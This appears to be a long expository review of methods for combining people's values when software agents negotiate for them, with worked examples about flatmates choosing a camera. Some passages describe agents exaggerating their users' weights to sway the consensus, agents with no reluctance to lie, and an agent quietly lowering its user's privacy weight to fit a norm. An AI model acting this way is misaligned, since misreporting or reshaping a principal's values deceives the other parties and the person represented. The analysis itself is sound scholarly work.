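Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest *p* = 1 for a city budget vote with high and representative turnout. They recommend *p* = ∞ for decisions that matter most to a minority, such as replacing stairs with ramps, and intermediate values of *p* to correct for low turnout among poorer residents. The advice about ramps assumes that the people with the most at stake also have the most unusual values. A wheelchair user may weigh cost and accessibility much as the neighbours do but have far more to lose. A high *p* would not help that person, but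 it would give extra influence to anyone with extreme opinions.

### A consensus that one party would refuse

Ruth and Daniel's average weights are 0.55 for privacy and 0.45 for safety. With these weights, all-day recording scores 4.5, recording only when the residents are out scores 6.45, the front-door camera scores 6.1 and no camera scores 5.5. The household would choose the highest-scoring option and install the camera that records only when the residents are out.

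This is a sensible compromise, and Nash's rule chose the same camera when the landlord was the fallback. But the formula doesn't include a fallback. If no camera can go up without Ruth's consent, she gets 8 points by refusing and 6.2 by accepting the consensus, so an agent acting faithfully for her would refuse.

Ruth might still have a reason to accept a common value system in advance, because she could lose over the camera, gain over the lodger and come out ahead over a year of decisions. To find out, her agent has to estimate how those decisions would turn out and compare the result with what she would get by bargaining over each one. It can't work this out from the distance between her weights and the consensus.

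The average, like any sum of people's scores, also treats Ruth's points as equal to Daniel's. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that doubling one person's scores can change which option has the highest sum, even though that person would still make the same choices. Making everyone's weights add up to 1 sets a common scale by convention, but it doesn't show that the scale means the same to each person. Alamdari and colleagues prefer methods that use only rankings. One is the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher a person ranks it. Ruth and Daniel rank the cameras in opposite orders, so the Borda count gives all four options the same total and can't choose between them.

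Another method based on rankings gives groups veto power in proportion to their size. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with a threshold that each person sets for what they find acceptable. A group can block an option if none of its members finds it acceptable and they all prefer a large enough share of the options to it. The smaller the group, the larger this share must be. For one person out of three, it is more than two thirds of the options.

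Suppose each of the three people in the flat accepts any option worth at least 5 points to them. Nina rates all-day recording at 1 and prefers the other three options, which are 75% of the list, so she can block it alone. Leo can block having no camera in the same way. The other two camera options remain, and all three people accept both. Using the median had led to all-day recording, which Nina can block here.

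The result is a shortlist, and Dong and colleagues leave the final choice to a later step. Their veto comes closer to an outcome everyone can accept than a consensus value system does, although a large enough majority can still accept something that one person rejects. The veto's effect also depends on who writes the list. If Leo's agent replaced all-day recording with five slightly different versions of it, Nina would have eight options and could block only the two she liked least, which would leave three versions of the recording she objects to.

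### Several agreements instead of one

When people's values differ widely, a single consensus may represent nobody. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets several agreements form, without a central program that collects everybody's values. Each agent starts with its user's value system and two tolerances, which set how far an agreement may depart from the user's interpretations and from their weights.

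Two agents form a link if their value systems differ by less than the smaller of their tolerances. In each round, an agent moves its value system a little towards those of the agents it is linked to, and a little back towards its user's original values. It then drops links to agents that are now too far away and adds links to those that have come close enough. The pull back towards the original values weakens over time, so the agents in each connected group eventually settle on a common value system.

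That value system is the one with the highest sum of utilities in the group, where a person's utility is

$$u_i(c) = -\sum_{j}\left(\frac{c_j - x_{ij}}{1 - w_{ij}}\right)^2$$

Here *w* is the weight the person gives to the value. Utility rises towards a maximum of zero as the consensus gets closer to the person's own numbers. Dividing by 1 − *w* means that a departure lowers utility more when the value matters more to the person. Ruth's weights are more lopsided than Daniel's, so this formula favours her. If their tolerances were large enough for a link, they would settle on a privacy weight of about 0.63 instead of 0.55. The camera that records when they are out would still win, but by a small margin.

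Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on a slightly larger set of value systems from the Dutch consultation and on 36 countries from the European Values Study. They chose the tolerances themselves, basing them on the quartiles of the distances between members, and gave every agent the same ones. At the lowest setting, a quarter of all pairs lay within the tolerance.

| Tolerance | Groups among 876 residents | Groups among 36 countries |
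|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not run |

One of the 45 groups was large, but many of the others had only a single resident. The researchers thought that eight groups best balanced a close fit with a result people could understand. One group's first choice among the six policies was to become a sustainable energy provider for the whole country, which another group ranked last.

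When the countries split in two, one group was mainly Eastern European, with Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity. The other was mainly Western European and leaned towards permissiveness. According to the article, the religious group judged divorce and same-sex parenthood more favourably. The country figures that Lera-Leri and colleagues published show the opposite, so the two groups' labels are probably swapped in the article.

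Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report a substantial improvement in individual utilities over the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. Utility here means how close the consensus is to a person's own values. Much of the improvement was inevitable, because a group of similar people can always find a value system that suits its members better than one for everybody. If every resident formed a separate group, they would all have the maximum utility without having reached any agreement. The comparison also uses squared distances to evaluate both methods, which the new method minimises by design and the *p* = 1 consensus does not. It would be fairer to apply both methods to the same groups, or to ask residents which result they would accept.

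Having several agreements helps with some decisions but not others. The researchers suggest that the municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas if like-minded residents live near each other. Ruth and Daniel, however, share one living room. If their agents drop the link between them, each keeps a value system that fits perfectly, but they still have to decide about the camera. A negotiator could at least use the groups to see where the disagreement lies. The program that sorted Swiss train travellers while learning their values had a similar use, but it didn't measure how far anybody was willing to compromise.

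### Comparing decisions instead of weights

The distance between two sets of weights can be a poor guide to whether they lead to the same choice. With the four cameras, privacy weights of 0.35 and 0.6 both lead to the camera that records when the residents are out. Weights of 0.32 and 0.34 are much closer, but only the first leads to all-day recording.

Abia Alonso and colleagues therefore propose a principle called minimal decision divergence. A program would look for the value system whose decisions are most similar to those that each person's own value system would produce. In a vote on a city budget, it would work out which projects each resident would fund based on their values, then choose the consensus value system that leads to the most similar set of projects. The researchers have not yet built or tested such a method, and they warn that the calculation may be too large to carry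 out. The method would also have to be designed for one kind of decision at a time, so Ruth and Daniel could not simply reuse their consensus about the camera to decide about the lodger.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say that their tolerances put this principle into practice by keeping an agreement close to each member's own values. But the tolerances limit only the distance between value systems, and a small change in values can still change which option is chosen. A member with a privacy weight of 0.32 who tolerates a move of only 0.02 could still end up with a different camera.

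Somebody also has to decide what makes two decisions similar. In the flat with three people, Leo and Maya would both choose all-day recording, so it matches more people's decisions than any other option. The program could instead add up the points each person loses by not getting their favourite. All-day recording then has a total loss of 8 points, all of them Nina's. The camera that records when they are out has a total loss of 4.4, with Leo losing 1.2, Maya 0.3 and Nina 2.9. Counting matches favours the majority, much as the median did, and adding up losses again requires comparing one person's points with another's.

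### Letting people choose the principle

Since *p* can decide the result, people might reasonably want a say in it. Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that a central authority should not choose the principle for them. In their method, HCVA, each person states what they value and how strongly they favour a utilitarian or an egalitarian approach. HCVA combines the preferences about approach into a single *p*, then uses that *p* to combine the value systems.

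Combining people's opinions about principles itself requires a principle, which leads to a regress. Trevorrow and Ajmeri start by combining the opinions with *p* = 1, then repeat this, raising *p* by 0.1 each time, until the result hardly changes. They then average the results and choose the *p* whose result is closest to that average. They acknowledge that this reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

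They tested the method on the 2016 European Social Survey, again treating countries as members. The values were tradition and enjoyment, and the decision was whether to support an EU-wide social benefit scheme. The survey didn't ask about principles of aggregation, so they used a question about whether differences in living standards should be small and counted agreement as a preference for egalitarian aggregation. But someone could easily want smaller income differences and still think that the majority should decide.

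The method gave *p* = 2.5. The researchers then had a program cast each country's vote for the consensus closest to its own value system.

| Method | First choices | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| HCVA (*p* = 2.5) | 10 | 76 |
| Midway between the extremes (*p* = 2.2) | 7 | 70 |
| Utilitarian (*p* = 1) | 4 | 27 |
| Several principles at once | 1 | 39 |
| Egalitarian (*p* = 10) | 1 | 18 |

HCVA came first, but only slightly ahead of the midway method, which doesn't require people's opinions about principles. The median distance between a country and the consensus was also smaller for the midway method (0.062) than for HCVA (0.114). The midway method won the most first choices in seven of eight sets of invented opinions about principles. HCVA won only in the set where people strongly favoured the principle that suited their own values.

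On the benefit scheme, the five methods gave support scores between −0.02 and 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the choice of principle made almost no practical difference. The experiment is weak evidence that asking people about principles leads to better decisions. People may still value being asked, but the experiment could not test this because no people took part in the votes.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri also assume that people answer as if they didn't know whether they would be in the majority. They give the example of someone in a minority who claims to be more egalitarian than they are, to gain influence for their own values.

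### Exaggerated values

People can also misstate the values themselves. If Ruth's agent claims that she cares only about privacy, the average weights become 0.65 and 0.35, and the household's decision changes.

| Option | Total with Ruth's true weights | Total with her claimed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Always recording | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Recording only when the residents are out | 6.45 | 6.35 |
| Front door only | 6.1 | 6.3 |
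| No camera | 5.5 | 6.5 |

There will be no camera, which is worth 8 points to Ruth instead of 6.2, and 3 to Daniel instead of 6.7. Her agent can try this exaggeration without knowing anything about Daniel. Having no camera is her favourite option and lies at one end of the range, so exaggerating can't push the result past what she wants.

Daniel's agent can respond by claiming that he cares only about safety. The average then becomes 0.5 for each value, and the camera that records when they are out wins again. Together, the two lies don't change the choice of camera, but the consensus value system now combines false reports of both people's values, and the agents will use it to choose a lodger.

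Under simple averaging, Ruth would have to claim a privacy weight of more than 0.97 to avoid the camera. Under the decentralised formula of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, she could avoid it by claiming 0.81 instead of her true weight of 0.8, provided the agents stayed linked. Such a small lie would be enough partly because the two options were almost tied and partly because the formula gives more influence to anyone who claims a more extreme weight.

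The median is much harder to manipulate. Dietrich and List (2026) prove in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that nobody can move the median of a single number towards their own opinion by misreporting that opinion. If Nina claims a privacy weight of 1 instead of 0.9, the median of the three flatmates stays at 0.3, while the mean rises from 0.47 to 0.5 and the egalitarian midpoint from 0.55 to 0.6. The midpoint does the most for people with unusual values, so it also gives the largest reward for pretending to have them. If the household switches to the median to prevent this, it goes back to ignoring Nina, even though her original weight of 0.9 was honest.

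When there are more than two values, using the median also lets a person raise the weight of one value by lying about another. Suppose three people weigh privacy, safety and cost at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1; 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3; and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The median for each value is 0.3, which adds up to only 0.9, so the program has to scale every weight up to a third. If the person who cares most about privacy claims weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the median for safety falls to 0.1 while the other two stay at 0.3, and privacy gets 0.43 after scaling.

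Dietrich and List show that the problem is general. They consider judgements on three or more matters where some answers restrict others, as when weights must add up to 1. They require a rule to accept every consistent set of judgements, always give a consistent result, treat people equally, and not favour one of two positions when the group is split between them. They prove that under any such rule, somebody will sometimes be able to change the result on some matter by misreporting their judgements.

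Research on city budgets, where shares also have to add up to a whole, offers a partial solution. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) notes that the mean gives voters strong incentives to misreport, and that more elaborate versions of the median can remove the benefit of lying. This is compatible with Dietrich and List's proof, because they count a lie that succeeds on even a single matter as manipulation. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) instead measures a voter's dissatisfaction by the total distance across all items. By that measure, the person who lied about safety ended up more dissatisfied, because the weight of cost also rose to 0.43, far above the true 0.1. Somebody who cared almost only about privacy might still think the lie worthwhile.

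The best-known result on misreporting is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s. It concerns rules that choose one option from people's rankings when at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order. Every such rule either lets a single person decide or sometimes rewards a false ranking. The theorem doesn't show how often a false ranking helps the person who submits it, and it doesn't apply when the possible opinions are limited, such as to a single weight on a line.

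Dietrich and List note that whether people use a chance to manipulate depends on what they know about the others and on whether they care about being truthful. Software agents could make the problem worse, since an agent can try thousands of false reports in a second and has no built-in reluctance to lie. Designers can counter this by checking reports against past behaviour, but this would also make an agent that had learned the wrong weights appear dishonest.

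### What Arrow's and Sen's theorems rule out

Kenneth Arrow's theorem is often cited as proof that no fair way of combining opinions exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists the four conditions it involves:

- The procedure can handle any coherent set of individual preferences.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.
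- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Except in the simplest cases, no procedure meets all four conditions. The theorem assumes that the procedure uses only rankings. The averaging method breaks the fourth condition because it also counts how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the flat with three people, Leo and Maya prefer all-day recording to recording only when they are out, but Nina's opposite preference is strong enough to give her choice the higher average. If her privacy weight were 0.4, she would still rank the two options the same way, but all-day recording would have the higher average. Someone who thinks that strength of preference should count, and that one person's points can equal another's, has little reason to insist on the fourth condition. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a consensus value system for Ruth and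 Daniel, but if they rejected comparisons between their points and used only rankings, they would have to give up at least one of the four conditions.

Even with rankings alone, a household may avoid the problem if its members' preferences follow a simple pattern. In the three-person flat, the cameras can be lined up from least to most private, and each person likes a camera less the further it is from their favourite. Majority votes between pairs of cameras then give a consistent order. That order puts all-day recording first, so a consistent result can still be very bad for Nina.

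Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no procedure can always follow unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over a private matter of their own, a result known as the liberal paradox. Suppose the flatmates have one indoor camera, which they could put in Ruth's bedroom, put in Daniel's or return to the shop. Ruth would most like to return it, but would rather have it in her own room, where she can switch it off, than in Daniel's. Daniel would most like it in Ruth's room, which faces the street, then in his own, and would least like to return it.

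Suppose each flatmate has the right to decide whether their own room has a camera. Ruth would rather return the camera than have it in her room, so her right makes returning it win over her room. Daniel would rather have it in his room than return it, so his right makes his room win over returning it. But both of them would rather have it in Ruth's room than in Daniel's, so every option loses to another.

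The averaging methods avoid this paradox because they don't give anybody such rights. It arises only when agents have to respect a private sphere for each person, and then only for some combinations of preferences. If Ruth didn't care what Daniel did in his own room, for example, the conflict would disappear. The flatmates could also avoid it by both agreeing to waive their rights, but Ruth would then have a camera in her bedroom that she was entitled to refuse.

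## Shared rules and arguments about what may be agreed

Ruth and Daniel can waive their own rights but not those of a visitor or neighbour, so an agreement that suits them both may still be one they shouldn't make.

In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2009) takes the Munich Agreement of September 1938 as the symbol of a compromise that nobody should sign under any circumstances. Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia, and Hitler promised to make no further territorial demands in Europe. The following March, the German army seized the rest of the country.

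Margalit (2006), in *Indecent Compromise*, judges coercion from the viewpoint of the person under threat, because a threat only works if that person understands it as one. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, apparently never claimed that anyone had coerced him, so by this standard Munich was a genuine compromise rather than a case of Britain giving in to a threat. A program that checked only whether the signatories accepted the deal would have approved it.

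Margalit calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains a regime of cruelty and humiliation. According to a review of his book in Foreword Reviews, he condemns the Munich agreement because Hitler signed it, not because the four powers excluded Czechoslovak diplomats from the talks. Harm to people who had no say is therefore a separate fault. It is the one that matters for Ruth and Daniel, because a camera in their flat would not help to establish or maintain such a regime.

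Margalit wants people to avoid rotten compromises "come what may". But as the magazine Commonweal points out, he also thinks compromising with Stalin's regime was more acceptable than compromising with Hitler's. Even when a ban has no exceptions, somebody has to judge which cases fall under it.

### A consent rule for the flat

Suppose Ruth and Daniel adopt a norm that nobody may record a person inside the flat without that person's consent. This rules out all-day recording, which would film every guest. It also rules out recording only when they are both out, because a cleaner comes on Thursdays while they are at work and neither of them has asked for her consent.

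With the norm in place, the front-door camera is the only option that both Ruth and Daniel prefer to the landlord's likely decision, assuming that decision is still worth 3.4 points to Ruth and 4.4 to Daniel. Without the norm, Nash's rule selected the camera that records when they are out. The change leaves Ruth better off and Daniel worse off, although the norm is meant to protect the cleaner, whose interests neither total includes.

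The agents apply the norm before they score anything, so Daniel can't avoid it by offering to pay more of the rent. He could ask the cleaner for her consent, and she might give it because she is afraid of losing the job. The flatmates would have to decide whether consent given out of fear counts.

They would also have to decide whether the norm binds the landlord. If it does, and he is equally likely to choose the front-door camera or no camera, leaving the decision to him is worth 7.3 points to Ruth. The front-door camera is worth only 6.6, so her agent would refuse the deal it accepted before. A norm can therefore change an agreement by changing what happens if the agents don't agree, as well as by removing options.

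This norm does not help the neighbour, because it covers only people inside the flat, and the camera it still allows could film her door. A second norm against recording other people's doors would protect her, but nobody will propose it unless someone thinks of her.

### Choosing rules that fit people's values

A program can help to choose among many possible norms. Serramia and colleagues rate how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and how praiseworthy it is not to, then use these ratings to calculate how far a norm promotes a value. For an obligation, the result is half the difference between the two ratings. A prohibition gets the same number with the opposite sign. A permission gets a fraction of the obligation's number, and the decision-maker sets the fraction.

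The score of a set of norms, Ω, is

$$va(\Omega) = \sum_{n \in \Omega}\;\sum_{v \in V} \kappa(v,n)\; r(v)$$

Here *κ(v,n)* is how far norm *n* promotes value *v*, and *r(v)* is the weight given to that value. If the decision-maker knows only how people rank the values, the lowest-ranked value gets a weight of 1, and each higher value gets one more than the sum of the weights below it. Three values would have weights of 1, 2 and 4. The program looks for the set of norms with the highest score, but it cannot combine norms that conflict or include a norm that a broader one already covers.

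In the researchers' example, agents walking along a path find rubbish in their way. Civility ranks above saving time, so it has a weight of 2 and saving time has a weight of 1. Cleaning up the rubbish has a civility rating of 0.8 and leaving it has a rating of 0, so an obligation to clean it up promotes civility by 0.4.

| Candidate norm | Civility | Saving time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must clean up rubbish in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
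| Agents must clean up all the rubbish they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Agents may kick rubbish aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

No two of these norms can go together, so the program chooses the first.

In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (2018), Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues proved that an earlier version of this selection problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every large case of such problems quickly, so the researchers use standard optimisation software for the search.

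The software can avoid only the conflicts that somebody has entered. In the 2018 article, one norm for an airport lets all passengers cross the border without further steps. The researchers list it as incompatible with a norm requiring everybody to fill in a form, but not with one requiring local residents to do so. They then give the free-crossing norm and the norm for locals as an example of a set that a program could select, although a local resident could hardly follow both.

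Serramia and colleagues also tried the 2023 method on answers from the European Values Study. The candidate norms permitted or prohibited adoption by same-sex couples and justified divorce. They again used the values of religiosity and permissiveness, weighting religiosity by the share of people who considered religion important and permissiveness by the share who didn't. They took religious people's average answers on adoption and divorce as the verdicts for religiosity, and everybody else's as the verdicts for permissiveness. All verdicts and scores lie between −1 and 1.

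| Country | Religion important | Adoption: religious, others | Divorce: religious, others | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 31% | 0.44, 0.61 | 0.56, 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Czech Republic | 22% | −0.09, 0.12 | 0.01, 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Albania | 72% | −0.64, −0.58 | −0.33, −0.18 | −0.62 | −0.29 |

The program recommends permitting both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. The researchers conclude that how a society interprets its values matters as well as how it ranks them, since Swedes and Czechs rank the two values the same way but judge adoption very differently.

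However, the values have very little effect on this calculation, because multiplying each group's average answer by its share of the population and adding the results gives the national average. The program therefore recommends permitting whatever the average respondent approves of. The survey question about adoption also asked whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples, which is partly a question of fact.

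The Albanian result shows a more serious problem, which is that same-sex couples' answers count no more than anyone else's, even though they would suffer nearly all the harm from the prohibition. The researchers meant the case only as an illustration, and they acknowledge that their approach is inherently utilitarian. If Ruth and Daniel used it, no payment could override their consent norm once they had adopted it, but the program would recommend the norm only if its benefits for privacy outweighed the loss of safety.

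### Judging rules by their results

Montes and colleagues prefer to judge a norm by what happens after people adopt it. In their view, a norm makes some outcomes more likely through rewards and punishments, and it is moral only to the extent that those outcomes fit the members' values. An agent could work out the likely outcomes by formal reasoning, or simulate a society with the norm and measure how far each value's goal is met. If the value is economic equality, for example, the agent could calculate how evenly wealth is spread in the simulated society.

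*Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) formally compares how well different norms fit a value. It describes a world as a set of states and the steps between them. A norm changes which steps are possible, and one norm fits a value better than another if the paths it leaves open lead to states that people with that value prefer.

The two approaches can give different results. Suppose the flatmates consider a norm requiring them to ask every guest for permission to film. Asking is praiseworthy and failing to ask is not, so the norm scores well by the method of Serramia and colleagues. A simulation might show that the norm protects hardly anyone, because almost every guest says yes to avoid the awkwardness of refusing in somebody's doorway. But the simulation could show this only if its designer had made the simulated guests embarrassed to refuse.

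Montes and colleagues want the agents themselves to choose norms together, by voting, arguing or negotiating, and accept that these norms may conflict with some members' values. Noriega and Plaza, in *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, deal with such conflicts by measuring how well a policy meets common goals separately from how acceptable it is to each stakeholder, given its costs and that stakeholder's own aims. A policy could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. In their example of a city's policy on water use, lower average consumption per person is a common goal because it serves sustainability, even though a particular household may not care about sustainability at all.

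### When rules and values drift apart

A norm that fits a household today may not fit it next year if, for example, Daniel moves out or cameras gain face recognition. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, say a community's values and norms are in equilibrium when they are aligned, so that members can act on their values without breaking the norms. Their examples of a mismatch include a vaccination requirement still in force after the pandemic and a strict mask rule that most passengers ignore.

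They describe two ways back to equilibrium. The organisation can revise its norms, or the members can reflect on their values, which may change their priorities or make them aware of priorities they already had. If the organisation always adapts, it may keep revising its norms to meet passing demands. If members never reconsider their values, the norms may grow more and more rigid and complicated.

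To decide when to act, the agents need to measure the mismatch. Counting violations isn't enough, because people may obey a norm out of fear rather than belief. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest also recording complaints, emotional reactions to enforcement, and small deliberate violations that members can justify. They want to find two tipping points, one at which changing values force a change in the norms and one at which a norm permanently changes people's values. Norms that change too slowly become irrelevant, but if they change too fast, people can't coordinate.

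This is a research agenda without experiments. Its goal needs a further condition, because a community could reach equilibrium by keeping a bad norm until its members stop minding. If the building required cameras in every living room and Ruth eventually got used to hers, her values and the norm would match. Her agent could speed this up by giving privacy less weight whenever it conflicts with a norm. Ajmeri and colleagues say that agents should ask the people they represent when necessary and that reflection shouldn't undermine autonomy. They also consider near-equilibrium good enough and think some disobedience may be desirable, which leaves Ruth room to keep objecting.

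### How a program decides which arguments survive

The flatmates will sometimes disagree about how to apply their norms, however carefully they choose them. Formal argumentation lets their agents settle such disagreements by exchanging reasons. Phan Minh Dung set out the standard theory in 1995. It represents only which arguments attack which others, not what the arguments mean.

Suppose the agents exchange three arguments about the consent norm:

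1. Daniel's agent argues that the camera should run while the flat is empty, because that is when burglars come.
2. Ruth's agent replies that it would film the cleaner, who has not consented.
3. Daniel's agent answers that the cleaner comes only on Thursdays, and the camera can stay off that day.

Nothing attacks the third argument, so the program accepts it and rejects the second. That leaves no accepted argument against the first, so the program accepts the first too. If Ruth's agent now adds that the cleaner often changes her day at short notice, the program rejects the third argument, accepts the second and therefore rejects the first.

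A program can generally accept a set of arguments together if no member attacks another and the set defends itself, meaning that some member attacks each outside argument that attacks a member. Researchers call a set accepted under such rules an extension.

There may be more than one acceptable set. If Daniel's agent argues for filming guests because it makes the flat safer, and Ruth's argues against it because guests deserve privacy, the two arguments attack each other. Each can defend itself, so either one alone forms an acceptable set. A cautious method starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and adds only those that the accepted arguments defend. The resulting set, called the grounded extension, contains neither argument here. A program can also list all the acceptable sets that can't be made larger, called preferred extensions, but somebody then has to choose between them.

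Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist who works on legal reasoning, proposed using values to make that choice. Each argument is labelled with the value it promotes, and each audience has a ranking of the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Ruth ranks privacy first, so for her the safety argument can't defeat the privacy argument, and guests are not filmed. Daniel ranks safety above privacy, so for him the safety argument prevails and guests are filmed.

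This shows the agents what kind of dispute they have, though it doesn't settle it. If somebody points out that the camera can't see in the dark, that defeats the claim that it would catch a burglar at night, however the audience ranks privacy and safety. The agents can put arguments that survive under both rankings straight into the agreement and need to bargain only about the rest. But like any strict ranking, Ruth's would let a trivial loss of privacy defeat an argument about a serious danger.

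### The Jiminy advisor

The best-developed system of this kind is named after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience. It is an advisor inside a device, and it holds the rules of everyone with a stake in what the device does. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) introduced it with the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The home can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police.

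The parents' rules give one argument against calling the police, which is that parents should handle bad behaviour themselves. The manufacturer's rules give another, based on the customer's privacy. The law gives an argument for calling the police. The teenager's side argues that smoking for medical reasons would not be illegal, but the home's sensors indicate that the smoking is recreational, which defeats this argument. Two preferred extensions remain, one in which the home calls the police and one in which it doesn't.

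Liao and colleagues choose between these sets by the values they promote, using a ranking with legality first and responsibility second. Under one way of comparing sets, the home calls the police, because legality is at least as important as any value in the other set. Comparing only the least important value in each set produces a tie, because both include health, which is ranked lowest. The outcome for the family therefore depends on both the ranking and the comparison method, a technical choice that few families would know about.

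Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, replaced the ranking of values with four stages, and ranked the stakeholders only in the last. Their example is a smart speaker that has picked up evidence of a threat to many lives. The stakeholders are the law, the user and the manufacturer, a company registered in Norway, and they supply these rules:

- **Law:** The manufacturer's device must comply with the law. A company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.
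- **User:** A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy. A device that learns of a grave danger to society should report it.
- **Manufacturer:** A device that detects such a danger should collect data without asking permission. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

The researchers also specify which recommendations conflict. Some conflicts run in only one direction. For example, protecting privacy defeats reporting the threat, but not vice versa.

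| Stage | What the program combines | Recommendations that can stand together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it considers each stakeholder alone | Law: obey the law. User: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data without permission |
| 2 | All the stakeholders' arguments | Collect data and report the threat, *or* protect privacy |
| 3 | All the stakeholders' rules | Obey the law, comply with the GDPR and report the threat, *or* collect data and report the threat, *or* comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
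| 4 | All the rules, and a ranking of the stakeholders | Obey the law, comply with the GDPR and report the threat |

At the second stage, the program lets the arguments of different stakeholders attack and defend one another. The user's own concern for privacy had ruled out reporting the threat, but the manufacturer's argument for collecting data attacks the privacy argument, so reporting becomes possible again.

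The third stage can combine stakeholders' rules into arguments that none of them had made. The manufacturer's rule establishes that the company does business in Norway, and the law's rule then requires it to comply with the GDPR. Similarly, if Ruth holds that anyone who works in the flat counts as a guest, and Daniel holds that nobody should film guests, their rules together forbid filming the cleaner, although neither had mentioned her.

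New arguments can make a dilemma worse, as they do here by increasing the possible sets from two to three, but they can also resolve it. In a variant of the example, the law permits the company not to protect privacy, rather than requiring it to comply with the GDPR. The program treats permissions as exceptions that override obligations, so only one set remains, and the speaker obeys the law and reports the threat.

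If a dilemma remains after the third stage, the advisor applies its own rules about whose norms take priority. In the example, the law outranks the manufacturer whenever a device collects data. The law also outranks the user if there is a grave danger; otherwise the user outranks the law. These rules leave one set, in which the speaker reports the threat. Liao and colleagues also prevent stakeholders from using their own disputed claims about a situation to trigger a rule that ranks them higher.

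The advisor can explain its recommendation by tracing the arguments back. It reports the threat because the only objection is the user's privacy, and the argument for obeying the law defeats that objection. A user who disagrees can see which step to challenge more easily than with a weighted total.

That step is questionable because the speaker ends up obeying a privacy regulation while refusing to protect privacy. The researchers had entered "obey the law" and "protect privacy" as incompatible, but treated complying with the GDPR as compatible with both. They say they aimed to build a system for discussing such dilemmas, not to solve this one. But the example shows that whoever encodes the conflicts can decide the outcome without writing any rules.

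### What each person could object to

Jiminy covers only people whose rules have been supplied, so it leaves out the cleaner and the neighbour unless somebody adds theirs. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) starts instead from the people an action affects. It uses the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's view that an action is permissible if one can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

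Scanlon restricts the reasons people may give for rejecting a principle. A reason must concern effects on a person, so the beauty of an empty hallway doesn't count. It must come from one individual, so people can't add up many small complaints to outweigh one large one. It must also be open to anyone in the same position. The neighbour can object that the camera records when she comes and goes, because anybody living opposite could say the same, but she can't object that she happens to hate the colour of the casing.

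In the researchers' example, a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette, and has to decide whether to tell another member of the household, perhaps the smoker's partner. The program proceeds in three steps:

1. It looks up how strongly the disclosure bears on each person's values and drops anything below a threshold of 2. The smoker has a 3 for privacy. The partner has a 2 for autonomy, because the information would allow better-informed choices, and a 1 for privacy, which the program drops.
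2. It checks whether each person is in a position to raise the reason. The smoker can object on grounds of privacy because the information is about the smoker, would go to somebody else, and the smoker hasn't consented. The smoker also has a 2 for autonomy, but the program's autonomy rule applies only to the person who would receive the information.
3. It compares the reasons that remain, one against one. Privacy at 3 defeats autonomy at 2, so the assistant says nothing.

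If four other relatives also wanted to know, each with a 2, the answer would be the same. A weighted sum would reverse it, because the five reasons for telling would add up to 10.

An earlier method accepts only the arguments that survive from everyone's point of view. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues considered this approach but found it too cautious. For example, a self-driving car might have to choose between hitting a pedestrian and scratching its paint. The owner has a reason to avoid the scratch, so a method that requires everyone's agreement might support neither action, even though the pedestrian's reason to avoid being hit is obviously stronger.

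In the flat, this approach takes the neighbour's objection into account without giving her a veto. If her objection to a camera that films her door rates 3 and Daniel's reason for wanting it rates 2, the flatmates shouldn't install it, even though Ruth agrees with Daniel. If a series of violent break-ins raised Daniel's reason to 4, they could install it despite her objection. This is close to the test of defensibility, which is whether the flatmates could justify the agreement to her.

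Someone still has to supply the neighbour's 3. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that designers will set such numbers or that programs will infer them from context. They warn that people could win by exaggerating if they set their own numbers, and that nobody has yet worked out how the numbers relate to what Scanlon means by "reasonable". Comparing the neighbour's 3 with Daniel's 2 also assumes that both are on the same scale.

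The program is also in some tension with Scanlon, because his reasons must be open to anyone in the same position, while the program uses how strongly each person feels. A neighbour who is unusually anxious about cameras would get a stronger claim than a calm one in the same position. Using one number for everyone in that position would be closer to Scanlon and harder to manipulate, but it would protect the anxious neighbour less.

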